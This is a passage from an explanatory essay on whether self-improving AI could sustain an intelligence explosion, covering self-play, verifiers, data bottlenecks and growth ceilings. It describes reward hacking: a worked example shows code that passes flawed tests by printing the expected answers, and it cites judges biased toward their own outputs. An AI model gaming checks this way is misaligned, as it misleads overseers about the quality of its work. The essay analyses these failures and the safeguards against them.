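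R-Zero treats disagreement among the solver's answers as a sign that a problem is suitably difficult. But the answers may also differ because a question is vague or has no answer, and then the challenger earns a reward for a badly written question. Zhao's system mostly avoids this by using Python to check that each task has a definite answer.

A problem writer can also get stuck without anyone noticing. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's challenger stagnated early, around when the solver levelled off, but standard measures of varied wording did not detect this. Problems can be worded differently and still require the same calculation. For example, one might ask for the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, and another for the number of seats in a theatre with 20 rows, where the front row has one seat and each later row has two more than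 the row in front.

According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), training that continues after the model has nothing more to learn from the problems comes to resemble self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce its own behaviour. Learning then stalls, as it does with perfect copying, even though the system is still writing and solving problems.

Most of the proposed remedies add outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which shows the problem writer a few human examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty problems, both human and generated. It compares R-Few with SPICE, a system that bases its problems on a large collection of documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives its problem writer and solver a search engine. Vocabulary dropout randomly blocks part of the vocabulary, which forces variety but adds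 no information. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found two requirements for lasting self-play: control over which problems enter training, and a reward tied to something outside the model. When either failed, self-play collapsed by default.

### Whether computation can add information

One objection applies even to a system with perfect problems and a perfect checker. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation can increase the information that a set of data contains about something else. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D the system's observations, B its background knowledge and Y anything it calculates from them. Then

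I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose exactly one of eight genes causes a disease, and all eight are equally likely, so identifying the gene takes 3 bits of information. If the published evidence rules out four of them, it provides 1 bit, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. However long a model reasons about that evidence, its conclusions cannot contain more than 1 bit about which gene it is. The model needs new evidence to get the other 2 bits.

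Zenil and colleagues show how a system can still make progress within that limit, using a list of n positions, exactly one of which is marked. The list fully determines where the mark is, but a system that has checked only b positions may not have found it. On average, it has learned

log₂ n − ((n − b) / n) × log₂(n − b) bits

Finding the mark among 1,024 equally likely positions gives the system 10 bits of information. After 512 checks, there is an even chance that the system has found it and has no uncertainty left. Otherwise, 512 positions remain, which leaves 9 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 4.5 bits, so the system has learned 5.5 bits on average. After 1,023 checks it has learned all 10, because a mark it hasn't found by then must be in the last position. The system learns all of this from a list that stays the same throughout the search.

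Chess works the same way. Its rules fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading them. By playing games, AlphaZero turned some of what the rules imply into usable skill. The objection therefore holds for the gene but not for chess. When something already follows from the information a system has, the practical limit is the computation needed to find it.

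### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence of how much remained to be discovered this way. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) settled a central question about how hard certain problems are. In 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method would need a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n.

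The new algorithm disproves the hypothesis, because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. As an illustration, replacing an exponent of n with n / log₂ n would reduce it from 1,024 to about 102 at n = 1,024, though this formula is not the actual algorithm's running time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic then confirmed the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The company labelled the paper as mainly AI-written and only partly understood by people.

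OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had already presented ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. In September, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 of the company's AI agents had resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American noted that Lean certification all but guarantees that this proof is correct.

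These discoveries followed from axioms and definitions that mathematicians already had, without any new observations. They also went beyond human knowledge, which a model that only learns to match human text cannot do. Training with a proof checker doesn't have this limit, because the checker accepts any valid proof, even one that no person could have found.

The results are weaker evidence about repeated self-improvement, because they show what trained models could discover, not whether a model would keep improving by training on its own proofs. A developer could train a model on verified proofs, but the gains might still shrink with each round.

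Errors can also remain when the checking is incomplete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers by an internal model because of mistakes. Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, so a person or another system still has to check that this statement matches the intended question.

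### What a checker cannot supply

OpenAI said mathematics suits AI because its problems are precise and people can check possible proofs. Most subjects lack at least one of these advantages. No set of axioms implies that a new drug lowers blood pressure or that a share price will fall next week. A simulation can replace some experiments, but its results follow from the theory and measurements used to build it.

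A proof checker and an experiment both give an AI an outside signal. The checker catches errors in reasoning from what the AI already has. An experiment can do that too, but it can also provide facts the AI could not have derived. With only a proof checker, an AI could avoid the stall in mathematics that comes from learning from its own output alone, and still know nothing about a disease that appeared after its training.

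In Chen's ranking, the most reliable judges cover the fewest tasks. The table gives the full order, with examples of what each kind of judge can miss.

| Judge | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal checker | Lean | A proof of the wrong statement |
| Running the output | A test suite for code | Mistakes that no test covers |
| A trained judge | A model that grades essays | Faults that the judge cannot recognise |
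| The model's own confidence or agreement | Majority votes in R-Zero | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |

Researchers are trying to extend self-play to the tasks in the lower rows. *G-Zero* (2026), for example, applies it to open-ended writing, which has no answer key. According to Chen and colleagues, no method for such tasks is yet nearly as reliable as running code.

### Models that grade themselves

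If a model judges its own work, its blind spots affect both the work and the judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often made their answers worse when they revised them. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in training that bases rewards on the model's confidence. The largest undeserved rewards go to the mistakes the model is most confident about, so training strengthens the errors that are hardest for it to notice.

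In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. According to Chen, the amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models increasingly rephrased what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to increase the amount of new content again. However, the experiment measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.

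A separate model may be a better judge, but it has its own biases. Chen and colleagues report that model judges agreed with people about 80 percent of the time in a well-known test. The model judges also tended to prefer longer answers, answers they had written themselves, and answers in a particular position on the list. A model trained against such a judge can raise its score by writing longer answers.

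Even a judge that works well at first can fail if training continues long enough. Suppose half the programs a model writes are correct, 49 percent contain ordinary mistakes, and 1 percent are wrong but exploit a flaw in the tests, for instance by printing the expected answers without doing the calculation. The tests accept 90 percent of the correct programs, 20 percent of those with ordinary mistakes, and all of the exploits. Each successor model learns to match the programs that passed.

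| Rounds completed | Programs that are right | Programs that pass the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 91% |
| 40 | 42% | 96% |
| 60 | 8% | 99% |

The ordinary mistakes disappear within a few rounds, and accuracy peaks at 97 percent. After that, exploits slowly replace the correct programs because they pass slightly more often. The pass rate rises throughout, so the system would seem to improve steadily if that were the only measure. Performance degrades despite the outside signal because the signal is imperfect and training keeps rewarding programs that exploit the same flaw.

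Chen and colleagues report the same rise and fall in research on reward models, which learn to predict what people prefer. True quality peaked and then dropped as training pushed harder on the predicted score. Another study they cite found a collapse even when the reward was correct. Models learning to code from pass-or-fail verdicts improved and then got much worse within the same run, with performance in some cases falling almost to zero. Keeping the model close to its earlier version did not prevent this.

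Developers can limit such damage by regularly testing the model on tasks not used in training and returning to an earlier version when the results fall. In the example above, new tests without the flaw would reveal the decline well before round 20. Developers can also reward sound reasoning steps along with correct answers, since rewarding answers alone also rewards lucky guesses. Some systems break a vague overall grade into many yes-or-no questions, which makes it easier to see where the judge goes wrong.

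### When the judge must improve too

A chess program can always use the same definition of checkmate, but a system that moved on from chess to biology and then to fields that do not yet exist would need new tests each time. Zenil and colleagues consider this the difficult case for an intelligence explosion. As a system takes over more of the judging, it becomes harder to tell whether its results are improving or only matching its own judgments more closely.

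The strictest proposal is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, so a machine that requires proof could miss useful changes. They add that practical systems do without such guarantees. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and keeps changes that do well on fixed coding benchmarks chosen by people.

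A later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the judge change along with the agents it evaluates. Zhang's description suggests a compromise in which the judge stays fixed during each stage, so the agents have a stable target, and changes between stages. Other researchers train a verifier on material that it helped to select. Chen and colleagues think the most important open question about this method is whether it escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

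A system could avoid the circularity if something outside it tested the judge. Suppose a judge ranks ideas for making AI training more efficient. The system tries some of them, measures the results, and trains the judge to predict those results better. It has to try some low-ranked ideas too, or it would never discover when the judge had wrongly rejected one. The judge can then improve without human grading for as long as the measurements remain trustworthy.

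Learning from rules, proof checkers and tests works best where success is easy to define, as with the cost of a training run. Present models are less dependable at judging whether a line of research is sound. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic compared with human reviewers. They also cite simulated physics experiments in which AI agents reached the right answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted, an error that a check of the final answer alone would have missed.

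Better measurement does not settle which goals are worth pursuing. A system with accurate tests, varied problems and a judge that predicts results well could still work on a question that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in and point out that a loop cannot detect it with its own criteria. It might do little harm in AI research alone, because cheaper and more accurate models would remain useful for a long time. It is a greater obstacle to the singularity hypothesis, which requires machines to surpass people in all fields, including those where people still disagree about what counts as progress.

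## Whether a self-improving AI would run short of outside data

The decline argument depends on the stronger form of premise 2, in which a self-improving AI also loses its outside signals. Few people who expect an intelligence explosion think that would happen. It is easier to defend the more moderate claim that information from the outside world might arrive too slowly for the explosion to be fast.

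### Autonomy and isolation

Zenil and colleagues point out that an AI can work without people and still be in contact with the world. For example, an automated laboratory could mix battery materials, test each sample and use the results to choose the next mixture. It could run for months with nobody in the building and still learn things every day that it could not have worked out beforehand.

Human involvement does not guarantee new information either. Zenil and colleagues note that a large collection of real data may correct very little if it repeats what the model already represents.

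Users can supply information without directing the system. When a programmer rejects a change that an AI suggested, the AI's developer receives a correction that did not come from the model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. They mention that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, can build training tasks from its user data. An AI could collect and sort such data itself.

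AI companies, though, currently get much of their outside information from paid human work. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent of this came from developers of AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. An AI in charge of its own development would lose this source if it stopped hiring experts, but autonomy would be no reason to stop, since the AI could commission the work itself.

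### Whether anyone assumes a closed loop

The classic accounts of an intelligence explosion do not assume that the AI would be cut off from outside data. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all imagined more than a model that endlessly generates its own training data. METR (2026) finds that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, all of which involve feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay from Interconnects, lists "The loop is closed" among the assumptions behind the idea, but there the phrase means that models keep improving themselves, which does not require cutting off outside data.

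The accounts that come closest to describing a shortage of outside data are set inside a data centre. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, systems become "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of fully automating coding. In the most extreme version of this view, progress could happen almost entirely inside data centres, before the rest of the economy adopts the technology.

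Even then, AI research would not be a closed loop, because the AI could try out new training methods on small models and measure the results. These experiments in a data centre would provide new information about machine learning, but not about medicines or what customers will buy. Salvaggio's comparison with a microphone and loudspeaker concerns a "fully enclosed" system, which is more isolated than any of these accounts requires.

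### Reed's case: the data do not exist yet

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks the data centre would be isolated enough from outside data to matter. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that superhuman ability in other fields would quickly follow.

He starts by observing that present systems get good at what they practise. Much of that practice happens in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic grading. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to correct one weakness in a leading model. If progress depends on such piecemeal work, an AI that has mastered AI research still lacks the practice it needs for everything else.

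Reed argues that the material for practicing most jobs does not exist. The internet has plenty of descriptions and advice, but few records of the steps someone took to negotiate a contract or run a company. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares learning other jobs from text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help where there are no records to learn from.

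He gives two reasons why simulation cannot fill the gap. The first is that an AI practising in a simulation cannot easily tell whether it is getting better at the real task. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so a system could raise its score without writing more usable code. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed uses "Goodhart Singularity" to mean an explosion in test scores alone.

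The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some information does not exist until people act. Whether customers will pay a certain price for a new product depends on choices they have not made yet, so even a perfect researcher could not look up the answer. This is a good argument that an AI would need real feedback, but it does little to show how much. Companies already predict customers' choices from earlier ones, and a better predictor might need only a few corrections.

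Reed extended the argument to AI research in an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Building better AI requires judging which questions to pursue, coordinating dozens of projects, and operating enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge needed exists only in people's heads. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, Reed expects that it would take months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. Many such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

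### Davidson's case: a better learner needs less

Davidson examined the same obstacles in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He concluded that they would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. The size of the delay depends on the stage:

| Stage | What could run short | Effect Davidson expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over AI research | Text for pre-training; records of research skills | Possibly a significant delay |
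| AI software improves rapidly | Examples better than the best human work; explanations of new methods | Probably less than twice as long |
| AI spreads to other work | Examples of how people do particular jobs | AI automates most work in competitive industries within about a year |

Davidson's main argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as people do, so it would not need millions of examples of every job. They would develop it on simulated and other digital tasks, then check it on a few real ones.

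A self-improving AI could get the outside data it needs quickly. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson is less sure that companies would share such data, because their private knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. He expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them, or if they are paid enough.

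Davidson expects two obstacles during the explosion itself. One is that developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best experts, people can't supply better demonstrations, so the AI has to produce them itself by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers it can check.

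The other obstacle is what Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations, discussions and programs, but a method that an AI invented last week has none of these. The AI could therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write a large and varied body of examples to teach its successor, but that takes computing power. This is the part of Davidson's account closest to the decline argument, though the AI's knowledge would become less relevant as the field moved on rather than being lost.

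Davidson argues that each obstacle makes every step harder by roughly the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each still takes half as long as the one before. In the growth equation, a constant percentage slowdown lowers k and leaves r unchanged.

The argument fails if the handicap grows. If the second improvement took twice as long as it otherwise would, and the third four times as long, each of the three would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, mainly that every new method starts without a body of writing about it. But he has no measurements from beyond human level, and good training material may get harder to construct as skills advance.

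### What developers spend on data

Davidson told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way", and AI companies are paying for more outside data. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates external spending on data for AI at about $9.3 billion in 2026, growing by 18 percent a year. By comparison, OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than five times as much.

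Training environments are a growing part of this market. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

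The table gives typical prices. The dollar prices come from Barber and Denain, and the yuan prices come from Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry.

| Item | Price |
| --- | --- |
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website to practise on | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Record of one user's actions | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430) |
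| Record of a complete piece of work | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) |

Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing power to train on one task, more than most tasks cost to buy. Developers could therefore pay considerably more for good data before it became their main expense.

The amounts look smaller when spread across the economy. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated AI. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, or about 600 per occupation, with nothing left for the environments. Whether 600 is enough depends on how well the model generalises. Foody has a commercial interest in the market looking large, but investors seem to share his view, having put $750 million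 into Mercor in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion.

Companies also use their own computing power to produce data, and Transformer reports guesses that this takes around 20 percent of the total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, but the companies do not publish a breakdown, so the 20 percent figure is possible but unconfirmed. It would also be a poor measure of outside information, since computing power used for data mostly produces more of a model's own output.

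This spending is evidence against the strong form of premise 2, because developers bought more outside information while AI was taking over more of the work of AI development. It is less helpful in deciding between Reed and Davidson, since it suggests both that money can produce the missing data and that present models need that data.

### The shortage of experts

Money can buy more training environments only if there are enough skilled people to build them. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments for leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits production. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, which requires people skilled at attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warned that anyone who tried to expand too quickly would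 produce "slop".

Barber and Denain heard a slightly different account from one founder, who said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. The two accounts may differ because they concern different specialities, as there are far more accountants than people who can break into an AI system. Foody says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, but we can't tell from that figure how many can write a task that challenges the best models.

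A company that checks outside data poorly could pay for human knowledge and unknowingly train on AI text. A researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company could be sure that its contractors were not just using language models to do the work. Huxiu reports rumours of suppliers who have experts endorse synthetic data. It also reports that Chinese developers have tightened their purchasing and blacklisted some suppliers after finding their data disorganised. Widely used material can also be faulty. OpenAI stopped using one version of SWE-bench after finding substantial flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it examined.

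### How much less data people need

The argument that an AI could learn from less data rests on the example of humans. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares how much language people and AI models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as many as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has seen a million times as many.

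Some of the gap exists because a leading model knows far more facts than any one adult. But Patel points out that models also need a great deal of data for each additional skill. Developers hire specialists just to demonstrate how to turn old documents into polished Word files, and he says each skill takes hundreds of experts.

Patel considers other explanations for the gap. Evolution may have prepared the brain in advance, but the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, too little to store the equivalent of a trained model, which takes up terabytes. People also learn from sight and sound, which could raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of that information and have the same general intelligence.

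Patel uses the standard scaling laws to show that building bigger models would not be enough to close the gap, even though larger models learn more from each example. In these laws, a model's loss includes one term for its limited size and another for its limited data. If the two terms are equal, an infinitely large model would remove the first, so the second could double without increasing the loss. If the data term is roughly proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.3, it doubles when the data are cut to a tenth. Infinite size would therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of about 10, while people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than models.

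Progress on the algorithms themselves is uncertain. Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient over the past few years, and Reed attributes most of the apparent gains to better data. Davidson largely concedes the point. He is unsure how much training efficiency has improved and thinks better data may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. He also says that limits on data quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs.

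This concession affects the estimates of r. Suppose that in the earlier example, where each doubling of research effort brought two doublings of efficiency, one and a half of those doublings came from better human data. If that data ran out and nothing replaced it, only half a doubling would remain, too little to sustain the loop. Davidson expects AI to keep improving the data with more effort, so he predicts a delay rather than an end to the loop. He adds that in many areas the data are already close to the level of the best experts, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

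Davidson is more hopeful about learning that happens while a model is in use. A language model can often pick up a new format from two or three examples in its instructions, without further training, and he expects an explosion to improve this ability greatly. The human brain also proves that efficient learning is physically possible, though not that AIs doing the research would find the method quickly if they lacked this ability themselves.

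### Self-driving cars

Driving is a useful test because people learn it quickly and companies have spent years teaching it to machines. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even if all 16 years of earlier experience count as training, the teenager has used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Transformer cites a case study in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improve through repeated cycles of practice and correction. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how fast each cycle can go. Unlike a bad chess move, a bad turn can kill someone, so developers have to test each version cautiously before letting it drive more widely.

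The history supports Reed's view of work in the physical world. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing power and researchers can repeat it at once. It also shows only what human engineers achieved with inefficient learning algorithms. Davidson could answer that a machine that learned to drive as efficiently as a teenager would not need so much driving, although its developers would still have to show that it was safe on real roads.

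### Where Reed and Davidson disagree

Davidson and Reed both expect advanced AI to require new discoveries, and think data will slow progress to some extent. They disagree about how much real-world data a good general learner needs. Davidson thinks a modest amount would be enough to confirm that a learning method works outside simulations, and that the AI would then need about as much data for each job as a person gets. Reed thinks AI needs large amounts of varied data, both to find such a method and to use it. In his view, researchers in a data centre could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a realistic range of problems to try them on.

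Davidson proposes an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learned very different digital tasks, such as playing *World of Warcraft* or using specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. Rapid learning from a few examples would be strong but not conclusive evidence for his view, because games and software give quick feedback and let a learner fail with little harm, which many real jobs do not.

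Transformer describes the dispute as mainly about timing. One side expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the other expects a delay of perhaps five years, twenty or longer. Davidson's obstacles would slow progress. Reed's could also stall it in particular fields, where a system without real feedback would stop getting better while its scores in simulation kept rising. But a shortage of new data would not erase what the system had already learned.

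## How an intelligence explosion could end

A shortage of data is only one of the limits an intelligence explosion could reach, and reaching a limit does not have to mean decline. World population, which reached infinity by 2026 in the 1960 model mentioned earlier, is an example. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the model's equation to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and put the date at Friday 13 November. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

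In the equation, population is roughly inversely proportional to the time left, so population doubles whenever the time left halves. Starting from about 3 billion in 1960, that gives 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but today's population is only a little over 8 billion. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation didn't allow for. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population in check.

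Thorstad uses this history to warn that fast growth may not last, but it also shows how such growth can end. Population did not collapse as the supposed singularity approached. It is still growing, but more slowly, and may shrink after it levels off.

### Four phases of growth

Ord sketches a similar course for AI, in which growth speeds up, settles at a fast but steady rate and finally levels off. Suppose, for example, that each round of improvement doubles an AI system's ability, A, and takes human researchers a year.

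| Phase | What happens | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People do the research | A doubles once a year |
| 1 | AI does more of the work, so rounds get shorter | Rounds take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 |
| 2 | Rounds reach their minimum length | A doubles every month |
| 3 | A approaches a ceiling, so each round adds less | Growth slows and then stops |

Growth is faster than exponential only in phase 1, which in this example lasts ten and a half months and makes the system eight times as capable. Phase 2 is exponential, but one year of it multiplies A by 4,096. Most of the gain can therefore come after growth has stopped accelerating. This weakens Thorstad's objection that acceleration rarely lasts, because a short period of acceleration may be enough to reach a very high growth rate.

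Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely reason for phase 1 to end. He finds it plausible that each round would then keep multiplying A by the same factor, as in the example. If each round instead added a fixed amount, A would rise in a straight line. Even without a ceiling, a system that started at 100 and gained 10 points a month would slow down, taking 10 months to double, then 20, then 40.

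### Where the ceiling might be

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling and treats all of them as levels at which A would flatten out, but they differ in how final they are. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Ceiling | Why growth would level off | Slowdown or stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems | Permanent stall |
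| Resources | The Sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others is slow | Slowdown |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics | Stall until a new type replaces it |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program | Stall until a new type replaces it |
| Training data | Available data lack much of what people know but do not put into words | Stall in some fields, or a slowdown if new data keep arriving |
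| The starting AI | The first system may have limitations that its successors cannot overcome | Early stall |

The resource limit would slow growth without ending it, because expansion into space could continue at a falling percentage rate. Ord describes this growth as cubic, meaning that reachable resources grow with the cube of the time spent expanding. Each doubling therefore takes about 26 percent of the time since expansion began. After 1,000 years, the next doubling takes about 260 years, and after 10,000 years it takes about 2,600.

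An intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions could stop at different levels. Ord observes that people often assume it would stop only at those limits, and so imagine the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The ceilings for hardware and algorithms also depend on whether the system can invent a replacement, which is more likely the more capable it is when it reaches the ceiling. All six ceilings limit further gains, but none would remove an ability the system already had.

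### Gains minus losses

The growth equation with A^r cannot produce a plateau, because improvement never stops in it. Ord therefore subtracts a second term that starts out tiny and catches up with the first:

rate of change = gains − losses

The simplest version is logistic growth, in which the gains are k × A, the losses are k × A² / K, and K is the ceiling. In the table, k is 1 per year and K is 1,000.

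| Ability, A | Gains per year | Losses per year | Rate of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | +0.999 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | +250 |
| 900 | 900 | 810 | +90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,210 | −110 |

Growth slows as losses catch up with gains and stops when the two are equal. A system degrades only when losses exceed gains, as in the last row. A system that starts at 1 never reaches that state, because its growth falls to zero as it approaches 1,000.

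The same is true of every smooth equation in which the rate of change depends only on A. To rise past 900 and later fall back through it, A would need a positive rate of change at 900 on the way up and a negative one on the way down, but such an equation gives only one rate for each value of A. It can describe a slowdown or a stall, but not an explosion followed by a decline. Predicting a decline requires adding something else to the model.

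Improvement could come in rounds large enough to overshoot the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 and each round changes the system's ability, A, by 1.5 × A × (1 − A/1,000). From 800, the system goes to 1,040, then 978, then 1,010, and eventually settles at 1,000. The loss of ability is small and temporary. A lasting decline would require gains to shrink or losses to grow for some reason other than the level of A, such as the passage of time.

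Whether a plateau leads to decline also depends on what the losses represent. Ord suggests that the second term could represent a system running out of room for improvement, or straining under its own size and complexity. A system that has run out of room stops gaining ability but doesn't have to lose any. If the plateau instead comes from real losses cancelling real gains, ability can fall as soon as the gains weaken. For example, a system that gains 50 points and loses 5 percent of its ability each year levels off at 1,000 points. If its gains drop to 25 points a year, it declines towards 500.

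A human population shrinks unless enough people are born to replace those who die, but a stored AI model does not wear out. It will give the same answers in a hundred years if someone keeps the file and a machine to run it on. A critic who predicts degradation therefore has to identify what would cause the losses and why the system could not undo them.

### What it would take for a loss to last

A capable system could keep its original training data and every earlier version of itself, and reject any successor that tested worse. If it did this reliably in an unchanging world, its best available version would never get worse. A lasting loss would require either damage that its tests did not detect or a change in the world while the system's information stayed the same. This argument is about a system that nobody has built, but some existing work is relevant.

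Current self-improving systems already take some of these precautions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes coding agents that archive the versions they have evaluated, so later rounds can start from any of them. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a rule called validated rollback, which has an agent return to an earlier program that passes the current checks, or pause if none does. In the main experiments, agents using this rule ended with fully correct programs that cut the cost of running a service by more than 43 percent on average, not counting the cost of the checks. The checks also take time, so in a fast explosion they could limit how short a round can be.

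*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a rule of this kind can prevent degradation under certain conditions. The system tests each proposed successor on examples kept out of training. If test results can differ from true error rates by up to ε, the successor must beat the current version by 2ε plus a margin τ. The rule also caps how flexible the possible successors can be, because a flexible enough system can fit any finite set of examples without learning anything general. With high probability, every successor that passes has a true error rate at least τ lower than that of the version it replaces.

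Suppose the current error rate is 30 percent, the best achievable is 10 percent, ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point. A successor has to score at least 5 points better on the test. Since every accepted change removes at least 1 point of real error, the system can accept at most 20 changes before it stalls. It may stall earlier, because a real improvement of 4 points could show up on the test as anything from 0 to 8 and so might miss the 5-point threshold. Using four times as many test examples would roughly halve ε and let the system detect smaller improvements.

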